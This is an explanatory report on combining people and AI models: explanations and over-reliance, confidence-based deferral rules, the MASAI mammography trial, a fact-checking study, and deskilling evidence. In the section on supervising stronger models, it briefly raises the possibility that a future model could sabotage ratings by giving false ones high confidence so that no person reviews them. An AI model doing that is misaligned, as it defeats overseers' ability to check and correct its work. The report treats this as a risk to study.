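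People working with the model were more accurate than either people or the model alone. On beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, the model scored 84%, and people who saw the model's answer and confidence scored 89%. When the screen also highlighted the words behind the answer, people scored 88%. Explanations did not significantly change overall accuracy on any of the three tasks.

That average combined two opposite effects, because explanations mainly made people agree with the model. Explaining the model's chosen answer made people more accurate when the model was right. When it was wrong, the explanation made them less accurate on beer reviews and logic questions, but not on book reviews, where most of the model's mistakes were easy for people to spot.

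Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting evidence for both answers whenever the model's confidence was low. People then agreed with the low-confidence answers less often, but their accuracy did not significantly improve, perhaps because doubting an answer is easier than finding the right one. Explanations written by a researcher didn't significantly improve accuracy either, but users liked them, so satisfaction surveys are a poor way to choose a display. On beer reviews, 70% of users found the assistance useful with these explanations, compared with 57% with confidence alone.

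Language models can now write fluent explanations for almost any answer, and experiments from 2026 give little sign that this solves the problem:

- In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The proportion was similar with neutral explanations and lower with persuasive ones.
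- In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), people classified news articles before and after seeing a language model's answer and explanation. Their agreement with the reference labels rose from 68% to 76% when the model's answer fully matched the labels, and fell from 26% to 18% when it fully diverged from them. They became more confident overall.
- *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of the AI's uncertainty, explanations of its verdict, and no explanation. People's average confidence was 5.78, 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7. What did affect it was the AI's certainty.
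- In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions. They agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without explanations about fairness and 56.6% with them, which was not a significant difference.

An explanation can be worth showing for reasons other than accuracy. According to the parole study, its explanations made decisions fairer, and a person refused parole may also be entitled to one. But neither reason means that explanations protect against the model's mistakes.

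### How people judge a language model's answers

Most chatbots don't show users a probability, so users have to judge an answer from its wording. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well they do this. Across two main experiments, 301 people each read 40 questions, each with a language model's answer, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure.

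When people read the models' ordinary explanations, they gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one only 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, so they contained useful information about the models' errors that the explanations did not convey. People also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

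In the second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Phrases such as "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the answers whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, people were noticeably better at judging them. This is encouraging, but the researchers selected those answers after the experiment rather than giving people a system that matched its wording to its confidence.

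Better judgement of the answers also did not lead to better decisions. Most participants knew little about the subjects. When they replaced a model's answer to a multiple-choice question with their own, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. A warning that an answer is doubtful is most useful to someone who can look up a better one.

### Source evidence

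Showing people the evidence lets them check an answer without relying on the model's own explanation of it. The evidence might be the signals for a sleep epoch, or quotations and search results for a factual claim, as in Google DeepMind's fact-checking displays. The reviewer in the study by Kang and colleagues had the best kind of evidence, because the other sensors contained information that the software had never used. The specialists who reviewed wearable recordings also had the signals but could not read them well enough to help.

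A model can still mislead people if it selects the evidence they see. Bansal and colleagues describe a book review in which the software highlighted a positive opening sentence. Without a second highlight on the negative ending, a reader could easily stop before reaching it. The screen should therefore make it easy to see the text around a highlighted passage and, where possible, evidence for the most likely alternative prediction.

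### Explanations with and without feedback

People may need practice to learn which explanations go with wrong answers. Berger and colleagues reanalysed the 74 studies in the first meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues to look for signs of this. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no outcome feedback. Only ten studies had any conditions in which participants learned the correct answers.

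| Conditions with explanations | Results | Average synergy (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without outcome feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| With outcome feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

People who saw a model's explanations but got no feedback did worse, on average, than the better of the person and the model alone. People who got both tended to do better than that, but the interval for the difference includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

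These are correlations between studies. None of the 74 studies varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, and studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways, such as using easier tasks or a better-matched model. The direction of the effect did not change when Berger and colleagues added the other study characteristics to their analysis one at a time, but 24 results are too few to separate several overlapping causes.

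In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, synergy was positive for participants who judged reviews with both explanations and feedback, but it was just as positive for those who had feedback but no explanations. Looking only at the first group, one could wrongly conclude that the explanations caused the synergy. A proper test would randomly assign people to receive explanations only, feedback only, both or neither, and compare their accuracy on later cases, once they have had time to learn.

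*Learning to Trust* (2026) uses a simple task to study what people learn from feedback. Participants watch coloured dots for one second, see an AI's answer and confidence, predict whether the answer is right, and immediately see the result. Different groups see confidence that is accurate, too high, too low or reversed. The task takes about nine minutes. A clinic could do the same with its own software's past answers, to check whether staff have learned how often the software is right when it shows 80% confidence.

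In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found an exploratory link between explanations and greater augmentation (*p* = 0.002). This is compatible with the negative synergy in the table because augmentation compares the pair only with the person alone. In the earlier example of 1,000 cases, the person scored 850 alone, the model scored 900, and the person with the model scored 892. Suppose explanations make the person accept 10 percentage points more of the model's advice, whether right or wrong. She gains 11 right answers and loses 6, for a score of 897. Augmentation rises from 42 to 47, but synergy is still negative, at −3. Her score improves because she agrees more often with a model that is usually right, not because she recognises its mistakes any better.

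### Advice before or after the first judgement

A person who sees the model's advice first can start from it and may finish sooner, but she never forms an independent view. Showing the advice after she has answered lets her compare it with her own answer, but she must work through every case herself and may then defend her first answer.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measured this second effect. Participants gave their own answer, then saw the AI's prediction, then its explanation. For each extra point of initial confidence, the odds that they would adopt a conflicting prediction fell by about 42%. If someone had a 50% chance of switching, a person one point more confident would have about a 37% chance. This reluctance to switch is harmful unless confident people are usually right. The explanation raised average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 without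 improving accuracy.

Having people answer first doesn't reliably protect them from bad advice either. In *The explanation makes sense*, participants classified each article themselves before seeing the model's answer, and many still moved towards that answer when it differed from the reference labels.

Few studies directly compare showing people the AI's advice before and after they make their own judgement. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians scored three points higher when they saw the AI's opinion first, but a trial of only 70 clinicians is weak evidence for either order. Most of the experiments on displays used only one order. Zhang and colleagues asked for a judgement first, while Bansal and colleagues showed the advice from the start. Their tasks and models also differed, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect of timing.

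A third option is to hide the model's advice from the person. The person and the model answer separately, and a fixed rule combines their answers, for example by taking the more confident one. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reanalyses data from Bansal and colleagues among others, reports that combining independent judgements improves accuracy. The model then can't influence the person's answer, but she can't use its advice to catch something she missed. This design suits tasks with a fixed list of answers better than a diagnosis that she has to explain to a patient.

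Kang and colleagues used a partial version of this by leaving the flagged epochs blank. They also suggest showing the two most likely stages, but note that researchers know too little about how seeing the software's answer affects a clinician's decision. A sleep laboratory could test this by randomly choosing, for each flagged epoch, whether the technologist sees the suggestion before or after she answers. Several other experts would score the same epochs without suggestions to provide the reference. If accuracy is the same either way, the laboratory can use the faster order for routine work and still ask the technologist to answer before seeing the suggestion on a random sample. Those answers would show how accurate she is without the software, which the laboratory can't measure if she always sees the suggestion first.

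## Dividing cases between the person and the model

A technologist who checks every sleep epoch spends much of her time on ones that the software has already scored correctly. A system can avoid this by combining both designs. The model settles the cases it handles well, as in a human-in-the-loop design, and passes the rest to a person, who decides them with the model's help, as in a computer-in-the-loop design. Researchers call this handoff deferral. Only if the system defers the right cases can it avoid some of the losses that Vaccaro and colleagues found when people and models work together, because the person no longer overrules the model where it is stronger.

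### When to hand over a case

Suppose the model has probability *p* of being right about a case and the person has probability *q*. An error costs *L*, whoever makes it, and a review costs *c*. The model's expected cost is *L*(1 − *p*), and the person's is *L*(1 − *q*) plus the cost of her time. Handing the case over is cheaper when

$$L(1-p) > L(1-q) + c, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p < q - \frac{c}{L}$$

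If an error costs 100, a review costs 2 and the person is right 90% of the time, sending a case to the person lowers the expected cost only when the model's chance of being right is below 0.90 − 2/100, or 88%.

| Model's confidence | Expected cost if the model decides | Expected cost if the person decides | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30 | 12 | Person |
| 88% | 12 | 12 | Equal |
| 95% | 5 | 12 | Model |

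The rule uses the model's confidence as its probability of being right, so the model needs to be well calibrated. If answers with 95% confidence are right only 86% of the time, their expected cost is 14 instead of 5, and the model keeps cases that should go to the person.

Errors often differ in how much harm they do. Suppose a missed cancer has a harm score of 1,000 and a needless recall for more tests has a score of 20. When the model is 95% confident, the answer "healthy" has an expected harm of 50 and the answer "cancer" has an expected harm of 1. The designer therefore needs a separate confidence threshold for each answer.

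### The person's accuracy on the case at hand

A person who is right on 90% of cases overall may be right on 98% of clear cases and 60% of ambiguous ones. If the model has 70% confidence on an ambiguous case, the 88% threshold sends the case to her, at an expected cost of 42 instead of 30 for the model. On another case, the model has 92% confidence, but she is 99% likely to be right because she knows the patient's history. The threshold leaves that case with the model, at an expected cost of 8 instead of 3 for her.

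Learning-to-defer methods therefore estimate *q* for each case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, trained a neural network on examples that came with both the right answer and the expert's answer. The network has one output for each possible answer and an extra one for deferral. Training raises the output for the right answer, and also raises the deferral output whenever the expert was right. If training works perfectly and the true probability of answer *i* is *p*ᵢ, the outputs are

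$$\text{answer } i: \frac{p_i}{1+q} \qquad\qquad \text{deferral}: \frac{q}{1+q}$$

The system follows the largest output. For example, an epoch might have a 70% chance of being wake and a 30% chance of being N1. If the expert is right about 90% of such epochs, the outputs are 37% for wake, 16% for N1 and 47% for deferral, so the system sends her the case. If she is right about only 60% of them, the outputs are 44%, 19% and 38%, so the model answers "wake". This is the earlier rule with a review cost of zero, and developers can add a cost.

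A simpler method trains one model to do the task and another to predict whether the expert will be right, then compares their confidence. Mozannar and Sontag show that this can waste a model's limited capacity. A simple model trained to fit every case may fit none of them well, even if it could do well on just the cases the expert finds hard. In 200 simulated datasets, training the two parts together gave accuracy an average of 6.4 percentage points higher than training them separately.

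The gain was smaller on photographs of ten kinds of object, with an expert simulated from real people's answers. The expert alone was right 95.2% of the time, the jointly trained system 96.3%, and the separately trained system 95.1%. But the jointly trained system handed 48% of the images to the expert, compared with 21% for the separately trained one. Given what human review realistically costs, the extra 1.2 points might not be worth more than twice the labour.

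Splitting cases can also make a system less fair. In a test on detecting offensive tweets, the classifier wrongly flagged harmless tweets 23 percentage points more often when they were in African-American English. The simulated expert's gap was 3 points. When the researchers combined the two by comparing their confidence, the gap grew to 45 points. Testing the classifier and the expert separately would not have revealed the larger gap.

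Many organisations buy a model they cannot retrain, but they can use *two-stage* methods to add a deferral rule to the finished model. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) describes both these methods and joint training. The "expert" in this work can also be another model, such as a slower and more accurate one.

Handing a case to a person without any of the model's information can waste that information. In an example from *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025), the model has access to one feature of a case and the expert has access to another. Each is right half the time, so every way of dividing the cases between them also gives 50% accuracy. A predictor that used both features would do better.

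### The MASAI mammography trial

In European breast cancer screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether a model could decide which mammograms need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, software randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported or standard screening after their mammograms. The women did not know which group they were in, but the radiologists did.

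Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the AI-supported procedure:

1. A program called Transpara gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Its developers calibrated it to put about a tenth of examinations at each score.
2. One radiologist reads examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
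3. The radiologist sees the score and reads the images. For scores of 8 and above, she then turns on marks that highlight suspicious areas.
4. She decides whether to recall the woman for more tests, and can first refer a difficult case to a meeting of two radiologists.

The screening results in the table come from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. The follow-up results come from Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, and the counts of interval cancers come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

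| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled without having cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms.

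The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new procedure if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the upper limit of the confidence interval was an 18% increase. The trial therefore shows that halving the reading did not cause many more missed cancers, but not that AI reduced them, because a difference of 11 cancers could easily be chance.

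AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers but had only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been diagnosed within two years otherwise. Finding them early may still save lives, since many were small invasive cancers. But 23 of the 76 were in situ cancers, some of which never cause harm. Reassuringly, Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the lowest-grade in situ cancers.

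The safety analysis by Lång and colleagues, which covered the first 39,996 women in the AI group, shows how well the scores separated the examinations:

| Risk score | Examinations | Radiologists | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |

The model never decided a case alone, but the deferral rule can help us judge whether it should. At the rate Lång and colleagues assume, 50 readings an hour, radiologists spend about 100 hours, or 5,000 readings, on the lowest-scoring examinations for each cancer they find there. If we ignore false alarms, letting the model clear those women would be the better choice only if missing one cancer were less of a loss than doing 5,000 readings. Lång and colleagues kept a radiologist on every examination partly because the legal and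 ethical position of AI reading alone is unsettled.

The program flagged the riskiest 1% or so of examinations, and radiologists were told to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 39% of these women.

MASAI changed the number of readers, the scores on the screen and the marks on the images at the same time, so it can't show which change led to the extra cancers being detected. It also used one reading centre, one AI program and mostly experienced radiologists. A British evaluation had similar results. AI increased detection by 10.4% and could cut the workload by more than 30%, according to *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* (2026), a sponsored article in Times Higher Education. Many Swedish regions have begun to use AI-supported screening, according to Lund University.

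### Fact-checking a language model's answers

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested a system in which the model settles cases alone. The task was to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Gemini were accurate. An AI rater split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations and gave a verdict. The researchers ran the rater 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. They measured the rater's confidence as the share of usable runs that gave that verdict.

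People recruited online rated the same sentences without help, and the researchers took the majority verdict for each. They then tried keeping the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and letting people decide the other 280 sentences.

| Who decides | Accuracy on all 1,918 | Accuracy on the 280 |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People alone | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| Split, people without help | 89.3% | 71.3% |
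| Split, people with search results and evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

Of the 280 sentences, people got about 30 more right than the AI did, which accounts for the whole rise from 87.7% to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to test it, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new ones.

These results also show that using a person's average accuracy can set the threshold too high. With no review cost, the simple rule would put the threshold at 80.6%. But the split beat the AI alone only at thresholds below 74%, because the sentences the AI was uncertain about were also harder for people.

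### Why evidence worked better than verdicts

Jain and colleagues then tested nine kinds of help on separate groups of raters. Only the combination of the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected significantly raised accuracy on the 280 sentences.

When the AI's verdict was right, this evidence raised individual raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%, even though they didn't see the verdict. When the verdict was wrong, the evidence made no significant difference (64.0% with it, 61.5% without). Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Adding the AI's confidence did not prevent this.

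Deferral makes it more harmful for a display to persuade people to agree with the AI, because the AI is wrong about 40% of the sentences it hands over. A quotation can still be useful when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it, and the rater has to reach her own. A display that works well overall may therefore be a poor choice for the deferred cases, and designers should test it on those.

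Another group saw AI-generated arguments for both verdicts, which neither misled nor helped them. This display had twice as much text as any other, so many people may have ignored it.

In a later round, after people had practised, evidence no longer made a significant difference on the deferred sentences, and showing everything, including verdicts and confidence, made people less accurate. Individual raters without help scored 82.7% on all the sentences, up from 75.1%. Practice may also explain part of the 91.3% result, because people from earlier rounds could take part in that one. Splitting the sentences between the model and practised raters without help reached 90.3%.

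### Supervising models that are better than their raters

Jain and colleagues see their experiment as a small case of what they call amplified oversight, which means using AI to help people supervise AI, even when it outperforms them. If an AI rater is more accurate than people overall, replacing its ratings with theirs lowers accuracy, as in the fall from 87.7% to 80.6%. Dividing the cases still gives people a useful role, rating those where the AI is weak and they can check the facts themselves.

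Dividing cases by the AI's confidence depends on the AI having low confidence when it is likely to be wrong, and on people not making the same mistakes. Developers also need trustworthy reference answers to set the confidence threshold, and these become harder to obtain as models become more capable than the experts who would write them. Jain and colleagues warn that future models may learn to sabotage ratings. If such a model assigned high confidence to its false ratings, they would not be sent to people for review.

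The study is encouraging for claims that raters can check with a web search, but much less so for work they could not follow even with good evidence, such as a long, unfamiliar computer program.

### Confident errors that nobody reviews

The AI in the fact-checking study made about 236 errors, and only 111 of them were in the 280 sentences sent to human raters. The other 125 were in sentences the AI handled itself. Even perfect raters could therefore have raised the system's accuracy only to 93.5%.

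A better model doesn't necessarily solve this. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, but radiologists were already finding these. For interval cancers, which they had missed, the share stayed at about 45%, so under MASAI's rule more than half would still have had only one reader. Some of these cancers were probably not visible at screening.

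The remedy, as with unflagged sleep epochs, is to have people check a random sample of the cases the model keeps. Checking 5% of the kept sentences, or 82, would turn up about six errors, which is enough to show that confident errors are a problem but not to measure their rate precisely.

### Reviewers who see only hard cases

Deferral makes reviewers look worse than they are. In the fact-checking study, people correctly judged 71% of the sentences they received, and the AI correctly judged 92% of those it kept. A manager who compared these figures might replace the people with the AI, which would lower accuracy on the deferred sentences to 60.5%.

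If developers retrain the model only on the reviewers' answers, its training data are skewed towards hard cases, as in active learning. Adding part of the random sample of cases that the model kept for itself helps correct the skew.

A sorted list also changes what reviewers expect to find. Lång and colleagues intended this in MASAI, where they hoped that knowing the risk would help radiologists raise fewer false alarms on low-risk scans and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. But if a scan with cancer gets a score of 2, only one radiologist reads it, and that radiologist has good reason to expect no cancer.

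### Queues that outgrow the staff

Suppose a reviewer can handle 20 cases an hour on average, and cases arrive at random. A standard formula for queues gives the average time from arrival to decision as 1/(20 − *a*) hours, where *a* is the number of arrivals per hour. With 16 arrivals an hour, a case takes 15 minutes on average. With 19, it takes an hour, and with more than 20 the queue keeps growing. A modest rise in deferrals, perhaps because a new scanner makes the model less certain, can therefore overwhelm staff who were previously keeping up.

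Waiting is part of the cost of review. If a long queue raises that cost from 2 to 10 in the first example, the threshold falls from 88% to 80%, and people review only the cases where they help most. This is better than making urgent cases wait behind marginal ones, but it leaves more of the doubtful cases to the model at a time when something may have gone wrong. The system should record the threshold it used for each case, so that an assessor can later see which cases would have gone to a person if the queue had been shorter.

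Delays also slow down learning about the expert reviewers. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that has to learn how accurate its overloaded experts are from feedback that arrives late and covers only the cases it sends them.

### Thresholds that go stale

The right threshold depends on the accuracy of both the model and the person, and either can change. An update can shift the model's scores, as it did with Transpara. Lång and colleagues planned to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers could run new versions on them. People improve with practice, as the fact-checkers did, or get tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity on mammograms was 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. If the accuracy of the person in the first example fell from 90% to 80%, the right threshold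 would fall from 88% to 78%.

Mou and colleagues built a deferral rule that uses the time and the expert's recent record. They tested it on photographs of objects, with simulated experts based on how accurate three real annotators were over a session. With the expert whose accuracy fell sharply, the system was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 90.4% for a fixed rule. The gains with the other two were 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points. Results were similar when the researchers used the annotators' actual answers, although the smallest gain could then have been due to chance.

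Most of the benefit came from knowing how the expert's accuracy usually changes during a session. When the expert followed the usual pattern, withholding all feedback on their recent answers made results at most 0.4 points worse. A clinic might therefore gain a good deal from a simple timetable of thresholds, but it would still need feedback to notice when an expert is having an unusually bad day.

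*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) reports that a continuously updated rule also beat a fixed 50% threshold. However, the fixed rule chose among three experts at random, so some of the gain came from choosing a better expert.

A system that has stopped sending cases to a tired expert can't detect when she has recovered, because it measures her accuracy only on the cases she gets. Mou and colleagues suggest sending her an occasional extra case to check. They also warn that employers could use a running record of each expert's mistakes to monitor staff, and recommend using the record only for deferral.

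## Keeping people skilled and attentive

Sending the hard cases to a person works only if she can still handle them. Using a model may teach her something, or it may leave her unable to work without it. A person who mostly approves correct output may keep her skill but stop looking closely. Skill and attention therefore need separate tests, one of how well she works without the model and one of how many of its mistakes she catches when using it.

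### Support agents during outages

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support agents for a company that sells business software. The company gave agents an AI assistant at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who didn't yet. The assistant, built on the language model GPT-3, followed each customer chat and suggested replies, which agents could edit or ignore.

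With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The least skilled fifth improved by 36%. The most skilled fifth did not become significantly more productive, and their resolution rates and customer ratings fell slightly. New agents took two months to reach 2.5 resolved problems an hour with the assistant, compared with eight to ten months without it.

All of this improvement could come from the software's help rather than from learning. But the assistant had unplanned outages, lasting a few minutes or a few hours, which showed how well agents worked without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that during outages, agents who had been using the assistant finished chats 15% to 25% faster than they had before first getting it. The improvement was small if the outage came after one month of use and larger after three, as one would expect if agents were learning.

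Outages were rare, so the estimates are noisy, and the researchers could measure only how long these chats lasted, not whether they solved the problem. Chats were 10% to 15% shorter when the assistant was working, and even shorter during outages. It would be odd for people to work faster after losing a useful tool, so the chats during outages may have been easier. Still, agents who had come to depend on the assistant should have slowed down without it, and there is no sign that they did.

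Only agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start became faster during outages. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think agents learned by trying an unfamiliar reply and seeing how the customer reacted. Before they had the assistant, their training was a short weekly coaching session, in which a manager might tell them only to handle chats faster. But agents chose how closely to follow the suggestions, so the keener ones might have improved more anyway.

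The strongest agents also followed more suggestions as time passed, although the quality of their work had slipped slightly. The company trained the model on top agents' conversations, so if those agents increasingly send the assistant's replies, later versions will have less new expertise to learn from. The researchers found no decline in the model during the study.

A randomised experiment at the online retailer Alibaba, *Generative AI in Action* (2026), found a similar split. Customer ratings rose most for the 20% of service agents with the lowest prior ratings and fell for the 20% with the highest. The paper leaves long-run learning and deskilling to future research. Wiethof also designed customer-service systems meant to pass experts' knowledge to novices through the model, but tested them only in short sessions with simulated customers or simulated AI.

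### Students with and without a guarded tutor

The result in school mathematics was much less encouraging. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher explained a topic, students practised with whatever help their group was allowed, and everyone then took an exam without help.

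One group practised with GPT Base, which behaved like the ordinary ChatGPT of the time. Another used GPT Tutor, which also ran on GPT-4 but had instructions to give hints instead of answers. The control group had only textbooks and notes. The table compares the first two groups' grades with the control group's.

| | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
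| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

If the control group had averaged 60 points on the exam, a 17% reduction would mean an average of about 50. If the school had looked only at the practice grades, it would have concluded that both programs were a great success.

*Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) describes chat logs that may explain why GPT Base did harm. Most students using it just asked for the answer, and it answered correctly only 51% of the time. Students with GPT Tutor more often asked for help or attempted the problem themselves.

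The researchers had also given GPT Tutor the correct solutions, so it was less likely than the other program to teach mistakes. The trial therefore can't show how much of the harm came from giving students answers and how much came from those answers being wrong. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so wrong answers would be less of a problem, but copying would be more tempting. The exam came straight after practice, so the trial doesn't show whether the differences lasted.

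Students misjudged how the tools had affected their learning. Those with GPT Base thought they had learned as much as the control group, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better. An employer who asks staff whether an assistant is weakening their skills should expect equally unreliable answers.

A plausible reason for the opposite results is that support agents who sent a bad suggestion soon heard from an annoyed customer, while students who copied a bad answer faced no consequences until the exam. The agents adopted only 38% of the suggestions on average, which fits this explanation, but the studies differ in too many ways to prove it.

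### Endoscopists before and after AI

Both of those studies concern people still learning. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines the effect on experts. A colonoscopy is an examination of the bowel with a camera. One measure of its quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Adenomas are growths that can turn into cancer.

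Four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected growths on the screen during colonoscopies. It switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared examinations in the three months or so before the software arrived with those in the three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 with the software available. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years' experience on average.

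| Period | Software | Examinations | With an adenoma | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Not yet installed | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After | Off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After | On | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

It may still have other causes. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Those patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not record. The doctors may also have hurried. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no data on withdrawal time, which can strongly affect detection. Withdrawal time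 is how long a doctor spends examining the bowel while pulling the camera out.

The results with the software on don't settle whether the doctors lost skill. An earlier trial found that this program raises detection by about 20%, so a rate of 25.3% with its help would correspond to about 21% without it, close to the 22.4% the doctors achieved unaided. This is equally consistent with a loss of skill and a change in patients, since fewer adenomas to find would lower both rates. Data from centres without the software over the same months would have helped to separate the two explanations.

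Budzyń and colleagues also argue that experienced doctors' skills are unlikely to change much in a few months. They use this to reject explanations unrelated to AI for the fall in detection, but it also counts against a loss of skill caused by AI. A lapse of attention seems more likely. The researchers suggest that people used to AI help become less motivated and focused without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms found fewer cancers when they expected AI support. If attention is the problem, retraining would do little for doctors who still recognise adenomas but have stopped searching the corners of the picture.

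The study is best treated as a good reason to run a proper trial. Detection of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. Other evidence suggests the opposite. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a study by Okumura and colleagues a reassuring signal for this kind of software.

If the fall was real, it also affects how researchers measure augmentation. Someone who compared only the two later groups would conclude that the software raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%. But the same doctors had reached 28.4% before they had the software. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some trials overstate the benefit of AI in this way. Zhou replies that this claim is hard to support without checking whether the unaided doctors in each trial had used such software before. It is safer for a clinic to measure unaided performance before it installs the software, because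 it can't recover that baseline later.

### Practice without the model

Pilots faced this problem earlier. The US Federal Aviation Administration advised them to limit their use of autopilot so that they could still fly when it failed, as Bastani, Bastani and colleagues note in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an early version of the school study. A sleep laboratory could do the equivalent by switching off the software for a random selection of recordings.

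Practicing without the model may not be enough to maintain skill. The Polish doctors did 47% of their later examinations unaided, yet their detection rate in those examinations still fell. Doctors usually don't find out when they miss an adenoma, so these doctors couldn't learn from most of those mistakes. Unaided practice should therefore include feedback on outcomes, preferably soon after each decision. For beginners, the school trial suggests giving hints first and complete answers only after an attempt.

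Measuring skill on ordinary work takes many cases. Reliably detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% requires about 800 examinations in each period, and the Polish doctors averaged only 42 each before the software arrived. A manager who compared one doctor's figures for two quarters would mostly see random variation.

A test with known answers needs far fewer. Suppose a doctor watches recorded examinations containing 100 known adenomas and finds 80 of them. If she finds only 65 in an equally difficult set a year later, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The second set must be new to her, and somebody should check its difficulty on doctors who don't use the software. A recording can test whether she recognises an adenoma but not whether she steers the camera to where it can be seen, so a complete assessment also needs some observed examinations.

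An organisation doesn't have to preserve every skill. Slower mental arithmetic does little harm if the software is reliable and staff can wait out a failure. The skills worth testing are those people need during an outage or to judge the model's output. The two sets of skills can differ. For example, a sleep technologist may become slower at scoring a whole night by hand but still notice at once that the software has confused wake with N1.

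### Inserting known errors

Overall accuracy says almost nothing about whether a supervisor is paying attention. If 1% of a model's outputs are wrong, a supervisor who approves everything without reading it will be right 99% of the time. Suppose three supervisors each review 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong:

| Supervisor | Errors caught | Right outputs spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
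| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 99.0% |
| Careful | 62 | 20 | 99.4% |
| Suspicious | 62 | 99 | 98.6% |

The careful supervisor removes most of the errors, but she is only 0.4 points more accurate than someone who reads nothing. The suspicious supervisor catches as many errors but makes the output worse overall.

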